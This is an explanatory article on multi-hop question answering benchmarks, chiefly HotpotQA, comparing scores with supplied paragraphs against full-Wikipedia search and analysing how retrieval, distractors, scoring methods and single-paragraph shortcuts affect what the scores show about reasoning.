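# Multi-hop question answering with supplied documents and with full-corpus search: what the scores show about reasoning

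## The two settings and how answers are scored

Multi-hop question answering requires a system to combine facts from two or more documents. Researchers use it to test whether a machine can reason over text, since many older reading tests required little reasoning. Yang, Qi and colleagues pointed out in *HOTPOTQA* (2018) that a system can answer most questions in SQuAD, a widely used older test, by matching the question to a single sentence of the supplied paragraph. Their benchmark, HotpotQA, contains about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs.

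Most of these questions are either bridge questions or comparison questions. "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" is a bridge question. The article on the band identifies Thom Yorke, and the article on Yorke gives the date. Yorke is the bridge entity, which the question does not name. "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" is a comparison question, and it names both people the reader has to look up. This difference matters mainly when the articles are not supplied and have to be found.

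Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, define the task formally. The system receives a question q and a set of contexts C, and should return an answer if some subset of C with more than one member entails it. They split the task into a function g that picks out the relevant contexts and a function h that answers from them, so that the whole is h(q, g(q, C)). In practice g is the retriever and h is the reader. The condition "more than one member" is meant to exclude questions that a single context answers. Taken literally, it does not, because if one paragraph is enough, that paragraph plus any irrelevant one is also a set of two that entails the answer. Benchmark builders also have trouble excluding such questions, and much of the dispute over multi-hop scores comes from this problem.

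### What the system receives

Benchmarks pose multi-hop questions in two settings. In the few-document setting, the system receives the paragraphs that the benchmark marks as needed (gold paragraphs), mixed with a few unneeded ones (distractors). In the open-corpus setting, it receives only the question and must search the corpus. *PRISMA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the settings by whether each question comes with its own sufficient set of evidence, and treats corpus size as a separate choice. Experiments therefore fall along a range, presented here from easiest to hardest.

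| Condition | What the system receives | What it must do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gold paragraphs only | The question and exactly the needed paragraphs | Read them and connect the facts |
| Gold plus distractors | The same, shuffled among a few unneeded paragraphs | Also pick out which paragraphs matter |
| Pooled corpus | The question and a small searchable collection | Also find the paragraphs, among thousands |
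| Full Wikipedia | The question and a searchable encyclopedia | Also find them among millions |
| Live web | The question and a search engine | Also cope with unreliable and changing pages |

In the oracle condition, the system receives only the gold paragraphs, which contain exactly the evidence it needs. HotpotQA's few-document version adds eight distractors to two gold paragraphs. MuSiQue, a benchmark of two- to four-step questions, supplies twenty paragraphs per question, of which two to four are gold.

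A pooled corpus can look like a harder test than it is. Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, sampled 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and merged the paragraphs that came with them. HotpotQA supplies ten paragraphs per question, so its pool contains at most 5,000. The full-Wikipedia version of HotpotQA has more than five million, and Liu and colleagues search 21 million passages. The pooled and full versions are both open-corpus tests, and a results table may call either one "HotpotQA".

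The documents on the live web change between runs, and the right answers can change too. Tests on a frozen corpus can avoid part of this problem. For example, *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) drops questions whose correct answers may have changed since the corpus was collected.

### Scoring the answer

Exact match is 1 if the system's answer equals the reference answer after both are normalized, and 0 otherwise. HotpotQA's scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, first converts both to lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the".

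Answer F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision (P) is the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference, recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that the system produced, and F1 is 2PR / (P + R). In an example from the documentation of LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting language models to documents, the reference answer is "Greenwich Village, New York City" and the system answers "Greenwich Village". Both words in the answer occur in the reference, so precision is 2/2 = 1. The answer contains two of the reference's five words, so recall is 2/5 = 0.4. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.4 / 1.4, or about 0.57. Exact match is 0, although most people would accept the answer.

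Word overlap can also reward a wrong answer. "Michael Jackson" in place of "Michael Jordan" scores 0.5, nearly as much as the correct "Greenwich Village". For yes/no questions the script gives no partial credit, so "yes, they are" scores zero when the correct answer is "yes". Averages usually appear on a scale from 0 to 100, but an answer F1 of 58 does not mean the system got 58% of the questions right.

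Many recent papers use a language model as judge, or count an answer as right if it contains the reference string. The scoring method can change the results a lot. Zarrinkia and colleagues scored the same 500 HotpotQA answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, in three ways. Exact match gave 56.6, answer F1 gave 67.9, and string matching with a language model as fallback judge gave 78.0. A ten-point gap between two papers may therefore come entirely from scoring.

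### Scoring the evidence

HotpotQA also has the system name the sentences that support its answer, and compares these with the sentences that crowd workers marked. Supporting-fact F1 works like answer F1, with sentences in place of words. Supporting-fact exact match requires the two sets of sentences to be identical. Joint F1 is calculated from joint precision, which is answer precision times supporting-fact precision, and joint recall, which is answer recall times supporting-fact recall. If the Greenwich Village answer came with one of the two needed sentences and no others, joint precision would be 1 × 1 = 1, joint recall 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and joint F1 0.33.

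These scores check only the list of supporting sentences, not the reasoning that led to the answer. A system can reach its answer by any route and then find sentences that fit it. *Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) describes an earlier HotpotQA system, Quark, that predicts the answer first and then predicts supporting sentences conditioned on it.

The search step is usually measured by recall at k, the share of the needed documents that appear among the first k results. Recall can overstate how well a system does on multi-hop questions, because finding half the evidence may be no use. *QueryFlow* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports full recall, the share of questions for which all the needed documents are among the first k. The two measures can rank systems differently. On MuSiQue, with ten documents returned, the earlier retriever HippoRAG 2 has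 higher recall than QueryFlow (64.4% against 61.6%) but lower full recall (31.1% against 37.8%).

Full recall also falls quickly with the number of steps. Liu and colleagues approximate the chance of completing a k-step chain as r to the power k, assuming each step has the same probability r of succeeding if the earlier ones did. At r = 0.8, that chance is 64% for two steps and 41% for four.

Even full recall can overstate how often a search finds the facts a question requires. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) checked about 6,400 individual steps of MuSiQue questions. In 27.3% of them, the search returned the gold passage, which ordinary recall would count as a success, but the passage did not contain the fact that the step required.

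### An accounting identity

Let R be the share of questions for which the search found the full evidence, a1 the accuracy on those questions, and a0 the accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy A is then

A = R·a1 + (1 − R)·a0

This is an accounting identity, so it holds for any system and any score that can be averaged over questions. For example, with the invented values R = 0.56, a1 = 0.60 and a0 = 0.10, A = 0.336 + 0.044 = 0.38. If the same reader got the evidence for every question and read it equally well, it would score 0.60, so the whole 22-point gap would come from search. Raising R to 0.80 with the reader unchanged would raise A to 0.50.

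A alone does not determine R, a1 and a0. A system with R = 0.90, a1 = 0.41 and a0 = 0.10 also scores 0.38, but it has nearly the opposite problem. Telling the two systems apart requires either R or a second run with the evidence supplied.

Real values of a0 are often far from zero, so a0 should not be set to zero on the assumption that nobody can answer without the evidence. Zarrinkia and colleagues report 78.0% accuracy on all 500 HotpotQA questions and 81.3% on the 454 where the retrieved text contained the answer string. This means about 21 of the other 46 were also answered correctly, which makes a0 about 46%. The same calculation on their MuSiQue figures gives about 18%. Both estimates are rough, because the retrieved text can contain the answer string without the full evidence. The string may also be missing for a yes/no question when both paragraphs are present, since the word "yes"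 need not appear in either.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to label whether the supplied text was enough to answer each question. When it was not, leading models of 2024 were still right 35–62% of the time. Some of these correct answers are guesses, which have even odds on a yes/no question or a question about which of two bands has more members. In other cases, the text gives part of the evidence and the model infers the rest. For a question about the original voice of a video game's character, for instance, the text named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series. The rest come from memory, which Joren and colleagues believe explains most of the correct answers, although they still saw some after removing the questions that a model could answer without documents.

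A system that searches a large corpus may also avoid multi-hop reasoning by finding a single page outside the gold set that states everything needed to answer the question. Mavi and colleagues warn benchmark builders to rule this out, but that is hard to do across millions of pages.

*StepGap* (2026), which describes an automatic checker for missing evidence, reports gaps in the support for 12 of 13 correct answers and 56 of 69 wrong ones. Because the checker flags most answers, right or wrong, and the sample includes only 13 correct ones, this is weak evidence that correct answers often lack full support.

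### When a few-document score approximates a1

With the documents supplied, R is 1 and the identity reduces to A = a1. This a1 may not equal the one in the open-corpus test, because a search returns other text along with the needed paragraphs, and that text affects accuracy.

Barati and colleagues measured how much distractor paragraphs lower scores by giving Llama 3.1 70B the same HotpotQA questions under several conditions. Its answer F1 was 79.2 with only the gold paragraphs, 71.0 with the two distractors most similar to the question added, and 58.6 with all the benchmark's candidate paragraphs, usually ten. The evidence was complete each time, so "accuracy when the evidence was found" can be anywhere from 59 to 79 for one model on the same questions, depending on which other paragraphs it is given.

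The kind of distractor matters as well as the number. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) cites experiments in which superficially relevant passages harmed answers but random ones did not, and others in which irrelevant passages misled models more when they came from strong retrievers than from weak ones. A few-document test with randomly chosen distractors will therefore tend to overstate a1. HotpotQA's distractors are better than random because its builders took them from a word-matching search on the question. But they resemble what a 2018 search engine would return for a single query, which may be quite different from what a modern retriever returns over several rounds.

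A selection effect can also push the other way. The a1 of an open-corpus run covers only the questions whose evidence the search found, which are probably the easier ones, while a few-document score covers all the questions. Subtracting one score from the other therefore needs care. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, supply the gold articles plus 20 others in one condition and search 609 articles in the other, and say the two are "not pool-matched". They use the comparison to diagnose search failures, not to rank methods.

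### Three meanings of "overstates reasoning"

Critics who say that few-document scores overstate reasoning may have any of three complaints in mind, and each needs a different test.

When a benchmark supplies the documents, it removes the search. The score may then be a good measure of reading but a poor guide to how the system would do with the question alone. Whether the score overstates reasoning depends on what one counts as reasoning. For the Radiohead question, a searcher must work out that the singer is Thom Yorke before knowing whose birthday to look up. In the few-document setting, Yorke's paragraph is already there, so removing the search also removes some of the inference, though it is hard to say how much.

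Systems can also answer correctly by taking shortcuts. Suppose that only one of the ten supplied paragraphs gives a singer's date of birth. A system can return that date without reading anything about Radiohead. Yang and colleagues saw this problem in comparison questions. Asking whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK is a poor question because the article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer it, whereas asking whether the two bands come from the same country requires both articles. A subtler shortcut is disconnected reasoning, in which a system combines outputs from separate paragraphs without using one fact to select another. Shortcuts raise a1, and they can't be detected from the identity. Researchers can test for them by removing part of the evidence and checking whether the score drops.

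The last possibility is that the model has memorised the answer, which can be tested by withholding all the documents. When Barati and colleagues did this, Llama 3.1 70B still reached an answer F1 of 41.9, compared with 58.6 when given all the candidate paragraphs. Memory may not account for all of the 41.9, since guesses and chance word overlap also contribute. *CRiT-QA* (2026) instead builds its questions on counterfactual chains, so that what the model remembers about the real world no longer helps.

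The few-document setting is different only in that it removes the need to search. Answering from memory works just as well when the system has to search, and some shortcuts still work too, so a good open-corpus score can also overstate how well the system reasons.

### When a low open-corpus score understates reasoning

The opposite mistake is to read a low open-corpus score as a sign of poor reasoning. With the invented values R = 0.56 and a0 = 0.10, a reader that always answered correctly when given complete evidence would still score only 0.60.

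But search failure and reasoning failure are not cleanly separate. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, distinguish evidence that the retriever could not reach from evidence that the system never searched for. Their example is a question about who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but a system may settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and use up its searches on Nell's marriage while the right passages are in the corpus. This looks like a retrieval failure in the record because a needed passage was not retrieved.

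To see how common this is, Wei and colleagues kept the retriever, corpus and language model fixed and added only a checklist of unanswered sub-questions to guide the search. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, wrong answers with a needed passage missing fell from 382 to 234. Accuracy rose much less, from 44.9% to 50.2%, as other kinds of error became more frequent. R therefore partly measures how well the system keeps track of the question, which most people would call reasoning. A low R shows that the system did not retrieve the evidence, but finding out why requires looking at its queries.

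## HotpotQA: the same questions with and without supplied paragraphs

HotpotQA's development set contains 7,405 questions, which a system can answer either from ten supplied paragraphs or by searching Wikipedia, so the two scores can be compared on the same questions. In 2018, Yang and colleagues' baseline system scored 24 points lower in answer F1 when it had to search. What that gap shows about reasoning depends partly on how they built the benchmark and how their system searched.

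### Writing questions from linked articles

Yang and colleagues found in pilot studies that crowd workers can rarely write a sensible multi-hop question about an arbitrary set of paragraphs, so they looked for related paragraphs. They built a directed graph from the English Wikipedia of October 2017, with an edge from article a to article b whenever the first paragraph of a links to b. The linked article b often supplies a bridge entity. Many links don't help, however, because many articles link to a country, for example, without having much in common with it, so the team restricted b to articles from 591 hand-picked categories.

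For three-quarters of the questions, a program picked an article at random, then an article linking to it, and showed the first paragraph of each to a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who wrote a question from them. For the rest, the program drew two entities from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and the worker wrote a comparison question. Workers also marked the sentences that served as supporting facts.

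One worker saw the paragraphs on Mother Love Bone, a Seattle rock band, and *Return to Olympus*, an album. The worker wrote a question asking for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the band's album "Apple". According to the first paragraph, the singer Andrew Wood died days before the planned release. According to the second, he was the lead singer of Malfunkshun, which is the answer. The worker marked five sentences as supporting facts, three about the band and two about the album.

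Even this example, which Yang and colleagues chose to introduce their benchmark, may not require both paragraphs. The album paragraph describes Wood as "later of Mother Love Bone" and mentions his death, so a reader could probably answer from it alone.

Yang and colleagues also classified 100 development and test questions by hand. In 42, the reader has to identify a bridge entity and then look up something about it. Another 27 compare two entities, and 15 ask for something that meets two conditions, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra". They judged that 6 needed only one paragraph and 2 had no answer. HotpotQA's "bridge" label is broader than the first group because it covers every question that came from a linked pair.

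### Ten paragraphs or five million

To find eight distractors for each question, Yang and colleagues used the question as a search query and ranked paragraphs by bigram TF-IDF, a word-matching score. TF-IDF stands for term frequency times inverse document frequency. In its simplest form, a term that occurs f times in a paragraph, and in n of the N paragraphs in the corpus, has the weight

f × log(N / n)

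A paragraph ranks highly if it shares heavily weighted terms with the question. In a corpus of five million paragraphs, a word found in 500,000 of them gets a logarithm of log₁₀(5,000,000/500,000) = 1, and a word found in 50 gets 5, so rare words count for much more. "Bigram" means that pairs of neighbouring words are terms too, so the rare pair "Love Bone" adds more to the score than the common word "love".

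Distractors chosen this way resemble the question, but the second gold paragraph of a bridge question may not resemble it. For the Radiohead question, the distractors would probably be about the band's songs and albums, which would make the date-of-birth shortcut easier.

In the open-corpus setting, which HotpotQA calls "full wiki", the system searches one introductory paragraph from every Wikipedia article. According to a correction on the HotpotQA website, this is the first paragraph with more than 50 characters. Qi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation*, counted 5,233,329 such paragraphs. The setting leaves out most of Wikipedia's paragraphs, since a graph of all of them in *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019) has 32.7 million. Because each article supplies only one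 paragraph, a system that finds the right article has also found the right paragraph. Yang and colleagues required workers to write out the full names of entities, so that most questions would be clear to someone who had not seen the paragraphs.

The few-document setting reveals which paragraphs are gold, so Yang and colleagues made a separate test set of 7,405 questions for each setting to keep this information out of the search test. The two settings share only the development set. According to the README of the HotpotQA code, the open-corpus version of that set is the same file with the top ten search results in place of the supplied paragraphs.

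### The filter behind the development and test sets

Yang and colleagues sorted their 112,779 questions twice before choosing any for testing. They first read three to ten questions from each of the most productive workers, who had written over 70% of the dataset. If nearly all of a worker's sampled questions could be answered from one paragraph, they put all of that worker's questions in an "easy" training set of 18,089 questions.

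They then trained their baseline reader on two-thirds of the remaining questions and tested it on the other third, rotating until they had tested it on every question. The 56,814 questions (60%) that it answered correctly and with high confidence became a "medium" training set. The other 37,876 were labeled "hard", and only these could enter the development and test sets.

Every test question is therefore one that a 2018 reading model got wrong or was unsure about, which lowers the scores a lot. If the baseline did as well on the medium questions under test conditions as it did during filtering, an unfiltered test set would give about 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 58 = 83, compared with 58 on the hard questions alone. This rough estimate suggests that the filter accounts for much of the benchmark's apparent difficulty. The filter also creates part of the gap between the baseline and human performance,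 because it removed questions the model could answer, regardless of how hard people found them.

The hard questions are no more likely to be multi-hop than the medium ones. Yang and colleagues checked by hand and found that 93.3% of a sample of medium questions needed several paragraphs, against 92.0% in the development set. The clearest difference was in the share of questions that ask for something meeting two conditions, which was 32% in the medium sample and 15% in the hard one. The gold paragraphs were also about as hard to find for medium questions as for hard ones.

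The filter therefore probably narrowed the gap between the settings. By the accounting identity, the gap is (1 − R)(a1 − a0) if a1 is the same in both. Removing questions that the reader could answer lowers a1 but leaves R about the same, so the gap shrinks unless a0 falls by as much.

### The 2018 baseline

The baseline reader was a neural network of the kind that did well on SQuAD at the time. Yang and colleagues trained it in the few-document setting, then tested it in the open-corpus setting without retraining, giving it the ten top-ranked paragraphs from a bigram TF-IDF search. Its scores on the development set follow.

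| What the reader received | Answer F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Only the supporting sentences | 66.98 | 51.95 |
| Only the two gold paragraphs | 63.58 | 48.38 |
| Gold paragraphs and eight distractors | 58.28 | 44.44 |
| Top ten search results | 34.36 | 24.68 |

Adding distractors lowers the score by about 5 points, and adding search lowers it by another 24. The largest loss is the 36 points between a perfect score and the score with gold paragraphs alone. Some of that loss comes from correct answers worded differently from the reference answers, but most of it is probably due to reading errors, and none of it comes from search.

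To estimate human performance, Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from the development and test sets and had at least three more workers answer each one. They treated the original worker's answer as the human prediction and scored it against the new answer it matched best, which gave an F1 of 91.40. On the same 1,000 questions, the baseline scored 68.99 with distractors and 74.67 with only the gold paragraphs. The gap between people and the baseline with distractors is therefore 22 points on the same questions, rather than the 33 points implied by the baseline's 58.28. It is unclear why the baseline did so much better on this sample, since chance should move an average over 1,000 random questions by only about 3 points. The original worker also wrote the question with both gold paragraphs in view, so 91.40 measures how well people read and not how well they would search.

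Later systems learned to ignore the distractors almost completely. In *Graph-free Multi-hop Reading Comprehension* (2021), a system that had to pick its paragraphs from the ten reached an exact match of 70.8, against 72.0 when it received the gold paragraphs directly. Some of this skill may be specific to HotpotQA. In *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019) kept the questions and gold paragraphs but replaced the eight distractors with eight different ones, also chosen by TF-IDF similarity to the question. BERT, a pretrained language model they had trained further on HotpotQA, fell 22 points, from 67.08 to 44.68. A version trained only on single-paragraph questions fell much less, from 56.27 to 49.64. If the new distractors came from further down the same ranking, they should have been easier to reject, so BERT had probably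 learned patterns in the original ones.

### Bridge questions lose most of the points

The fall from 58.28 to 34.36 is very uneven across question types. Min and colleagues found the same pattern with two stronger readers, BERT and their own DecompRC, which splits a question into simpler ones. They used 30 search results per question for both readers.

| Reader | Bridge, few-document | Bridge, full wiki | Comparison, few-document | Comparison, full wiki |
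|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 baseline | 59.09 | 30.42 | 55.05 | 50.70 |
| BERT | 69.41 | 34.77 | 57.81 | 52.85 |
| DecompRC | 72.53 | 40.30 | 62.78 | 55.04 |

The baseline loses 29 points on bridge questions and 4 on comparison questions. The development set has 5,918 bridge questions and 1,487 comparison questions, so bridge questions account for about 96% of the overall drop.

Yang and colleagues explain this by noting that a bridge question usually names only one of its two entities. *Multi-step Entity-centric Information Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Godbole, Kavarthapu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about which county the American artist Ron Teachworth comes from. Teachworth's article mentions the city of Rochester Hills, and the article on Rochester Hills mentions Oakland County. The second article shares almost nothing with the question except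 the word "county", which appears in a huge number of other articles.

The small loss on comparison questions may also flatter the readers, which can guess many of the answers with even odds.

### What Hits@10 measures

Yang and colleagues report a Hits@10 of 56.06 for their search on the development set. This is almost certainly the average recall over the two gold paragraphs, not the share of questions for which the search found both. Qi and colleagues evaluated the same search system and got an average recall of 55.71% for the top ten results, but it returned both paragraphs for only 28.21% of the questions, so R in the accounting identity is about 0.28. These two percentages imply that the search found exactly one gold paragraph for about 55% of the questions and neither for about 17%.

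The difference matters when estimating how often the baseline succeeds without the full evidence. Taking the few-document score of 58.28 as a1, the identity gives

a0 = (34.36 − 0.28 × 58.28) / 0.72 ≈ 25

With R = 0.56, the same calculation would give a0 ≈ 4, suggesting that the baseline almost never answers a question correctly without both gold paragraphs. An F1 of 25 is more believable, because for most of these questions the reader still had one gold paragraph, which may have contained the answer. Other articles can also help. Wikipedia's article on Andrew Wood, for instance, would probably mention both bands, although the benchmark doesn't count it as evidence.

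Other experiments with word-matching search also show that finding one gold paragraph is much easier than finding both. *Multi-Hop Paragraph Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2019) reports at least one gold paragraph among the top 32 results for over 90% of the questions. In *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths*, both gold paragraphs were among the top 20 results for 35.1% of the questions. Qi and colleagues also tried Elasticsearch, a standard search engine, with the question as the query. Its top ten results included both paragraphs for 36.91% of all questions but only 27.88% of the non-comparison ones, which implies about 73% for comparison questions.

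Godbole and colleagues report a lower figure, 25.9%, for BM25, a refinement of TF-IDF. This may be because they left out comparison questions. Their two groups of evaluation questions, 1,184 and 4,734, add up to the number of bridge questions.

### The same reader with better search

If search causes most of the drop, better search should recover most of it without any change to the reading model. Qi and colleagues tested this by giving the same reading model the results of three search methods. The third, their GoldEn Retriever, uses the results of its first query to write the second.

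| Search method | Both gold paragraphs found | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA's original search | 28.21% | 36.34 |
| Elasticsearch, with the question as query | 36.91% | 38.19 |
| GoldEn Retriever | 61.01% | 49.79 |

From the first row to the last, the share of questions with full evidence rises by 33 points and F1 by 13. If a1 and a0 stayed the same throughout, the difference between them is 13.45 / 0.328, or about 41 points, with a0 at 25 and a1 at 66. The Elasticsearch result is 1.7 points below the prediction from these values, so the assumption is only roughly right. Still, the a0 of 25 matches the estimate for the 2018 baseline, which came from a different calculation and a slightly different reader.

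Qi and colleagues also let their system search with ideal queries derived from the gold paragraphs. F1 rose to 62.32, a little above the original baseline's few-document score. Separately, Godbole and colleagues raised the test F1 of a reader model with the 2018 design from 35.67 to 46.26 by changing only its search results.

These experiments support the claim of Yang and colleagues that the drop is "largely due to the difficulty of retrieving both entities". But the reader probably contributed too, because it was trained on HotpotQA with both gold paragraphs always present and never had to deal with missing evidence. In *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths*, a reader scored 72.4 on full wiki when trained on both wrong and gold paragraphs, and 53.7 when trained on gold paragraphs alone. The 2018 baseline was trained with distractors too, so the effect on its score was probably smaller.

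### Does full wiki "truly" test multi-hop reasoning?

Yang and colleagues wrote that the full wiki setting "truly tests" multi-hop reasoning "in the wild". This is hard to square with their own finding that most of the drop comes from search. Their baseline sent the question to the search engine once, word for word, so it had no chance to work out that Ron Teachworth comes from Rochester Hills and then look up the city. Its low score on bridge questions therefore shows that the second article seldom resembles the question in wording. The few-document score of 59.09 is better evidence of how well the baseline could have reasoned with both articles.

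The statement makes more sense for a system that searches in several steps, since it usually has to identify the bridge entity to write a good second query. Full wiki can then reveal weaknesses that have little effect in the few-document setting. In one experiment in *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths*, the retriever processed each paragraph independently of the question. F1 fell by 1.2 points in the few-document setting (81.2 to 80.0) and by 16.8 points on full wiki (64.1 to 47.3). With only ten paragraphs to choose from, even the weaker retriever nearly always had the right pair among its candidates.

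But a system can also find the second article without identifying the bridge entity. Yang and colleagues took their bridge pairs from hyperlinks, so a link normally connects the two gold paragraphs of a bridge question. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths* reports that adding every paragraph linked from the top 20 search results raises the share of questions with both gold paragraphs in the pool from 35.1% to 75.4%. This step requires no reasoning, although the system still has to pick the right paragraph from a much larger pool. For real questions, the paragraphs containing the evidence may not be linked.

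Qi and colleagues later described the few-document setting as suitable for testing reasoning over supplied documents but "far from a realistic one". They also cited evidence that systems can game it, so they worked only on full wiki. Their argument about realism is strong, but the one about gaming is weaker because full wiki uses questions from the same pool and some shortcuts still work there. Later experiments with single-paragraph readers suggest that questions answerable from one paragraph are far more common than the 6% in the hand-checked sample.

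### The leaderboards

The official leaderboards on the HotpotQA website rank systems by joint F1. As of June 2025, Beam Retrieval, an August 2023 entry from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Tencent, led the few-document setting with an answer F1 of 85.04 and a joint F1 of 77.54. AISO, a May 2021 entry from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the full-wiki setting with an answer F1 of 80.52 and a joint F1 of 72.00.

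Some systems appear on both boards, which makes it possible to follow the gap in answer F1 over time.

| System | Date of entry | Few-document | Full wiki | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | October 2018 | 59.02 | 32.89 | 26.1 |
| QFE | November 2018 | 68.06 | 38.06 | 30.0 |
| HGN | September and October 2019 | 79.36 | 69.16 | 10.2 |
| GAR-BERT | May 2021 | 76.35 | 64.84 | 11.5 |
| Leader on each board | August 2023 and May 2021 | 85.04 | 80.52 | 4.5 |

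QFE beat the baseline by 9 points with the paragraphs supplied but by only 5 on full wiki, so the gap between the two settings widened. The identity predicts this if reading improves and search does not, since a better reader helps mainly where the evidence is available. The gap shrank once systems searched better, as HGN did on full wiki. The last row compares two systems on two test sets, but Yang and colleagues divided the hard questions at random, so neither set should be much harder than the other.

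The leaderboards are a poor guide to current models. The newest dated full wiki entry, from June 2024, uses a Mistral language model and has an answer F1 of 22.14. The leading systems are specialised and can learn the crowd workers' short answer style from HotpotQA's 90,000 training questions. General language models usually do not get this training, and word-overlap scoring lowers their scores when they give longer answers. This may explain part of the gap between the 85.04 at the top of the few-document leaderboard and the 58.6 that Barati and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 70B with all the candidate paragraphs.

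## Answering two-paragraph questions from one paragraph

Yang and colleagues found that only 6 of the 100 questions they checked by hand needed just one paragraph. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested that figure in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* using single-paragraph BERT, a model that cannot combine paragraphs. Its answer F1 in HotpotQA's few-document setting was 67.08, within 3 points of the best system on the leaderboard at the time.

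### A reader that takes one paragraph at a time

Single-paragraph BERT runs ten times per question, each time on the question and one of the ten supplied paragraphs. Each run produces a candidate answer copied from the paragraph, plus four scores. Three of the scores rate the kinds of answer it could give: the copied text, "yes" or "no". The other score, y_empty, is high when the paragraph seems to contain no answer. In training, its target is 0 for the paragraph that contains the answer and 1 for the rest. The final answer comes from paragraph

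j = argmin_i y_empty(i)

which is the paragraph with the lowest y_empty. The ten runs share nothing except this comparison of ten numbers, so a name that appears in one paragraph cannot help the reader choose another.

On March 4, 2019, the best few-document entry on the leaderboard had a test F1 of 69.76, and DecompRC, which splits a question into simpler ones, had 69.63. Sewon Min was also the DecompRC paper's lead author, and the "BERT" in its comparisons matches single-paragraph BERT to the second decimal in both settings, so it is almost certainly the same model. If so, single-paragraph BERT scored higher on bridge questions (69.41), which were supposed to need a chain of facts, than on comparison questions (57.81).

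### One animal in ten paragraphs

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. One gold paragraph states that the Lomako Forest Reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects the bonobo. The other gives the answer, describing the bonobo as "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee". The intended route is to identify the bonobo from the first paragraph and then find its old name in the second.

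The eight distractors cover a quarry reserve in northern France, a French commune with fossil beds, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, a national park in Guadeloupe and several reserves and small islands in the Caribbean. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. A reader who looks for an animal with a former name can find "pygmy chimpanzee" without knowing what the reserve protects. Min and colleagues call this entity-type matching, where the question asks for a type of thing that only one paragraph contains.

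HotpotQA's distractors come from a word-matching search, which makes this likely. The question has many words about French-named nature reserves, so the search returned other reserves, which compete with the Lomako paragraph, but no other apes to compete with the bonobo paragraph. When the second paragraph of a bridge question shares few words with the question, it is hard to find but also has few competitors.

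This pattern seems to be general. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) measured how well similarity to the question separates gold paragraphs from distractors for 543 HotpotQA bridge questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. The score was 0.927 for the paragraph that contains the bridge entity but not the answer, and 0.796 for the one that contains the answer.

Min and colleagues tested how much of the question the model needs by keeping only five words of each question, starting at the question word. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name". Most of the shortened questions no longer identify anything in particular, yet single-paragraph BERT's F1 fell by only 15 points, from 67.08 to 52.13.

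Language models can take the same shortcut. In an example from *CRiT-QA*, a model was asked which county contains Mark Dismore's birthplace. It received only a paragraph about Greenfield, the seat of Hancock County, Indiana, and correctly answered "Hancock County". When asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable.

### How many questions one paragraph can answer

Min and colleagues also ran the experiment on people. They gave graduate students in natural language processing 200 bridge questions with nine paragraphs each, withholding the gold paragraph that does not contain the answer. A separate group of students answered the same questions with all ten paragraphs. Answer F1 was 82.06 with nine paragraphs and 87.37 with ten. Differences between the two groups may account for some of this small gap.

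A one-paragraph reader can therefore score higher on bridge questions than single-paragraph BERT's 69.41. A system could probably reach about 80 on these questions without using the other gold paragraph, so even a score of 80 would be weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning.

Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, considering the ten paragraphs supplied with each, to find out why one paragraph is so often enough.

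| Category | Share | What the example asks for | Is one paragraph enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor | No, several universities appear in the ten paragraphs |
| Weak distractors | 35% | The government position of the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* | Yes, only one actress in the ten paragraphs held such a position |
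| Redundant evidence | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, also described as the father of modern American shipbuilding | Yes, the company has one founder, so the description adds nothing |
| Single-hop | 8% | The release date of an album by the band Poison | Yes, one sentence gives everything |

The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. With 100 questions, the 27% could easily be anywhere from 18% to 36%.

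The 27% is the share of questions for which one paragraph does not settle the answer, but readers may still get many of them right. If the students with nine paragraphs had scored zero on 27% of the questions and as well as the others on the rest, their F1 would have dropped by about 24 points instead of 5. Some students probably guessed between two or three candidates of the right type, or already knew part of the answer. Min and colleagues point out that a one-paragraph model could also gain from such guesses, but they did not test this.

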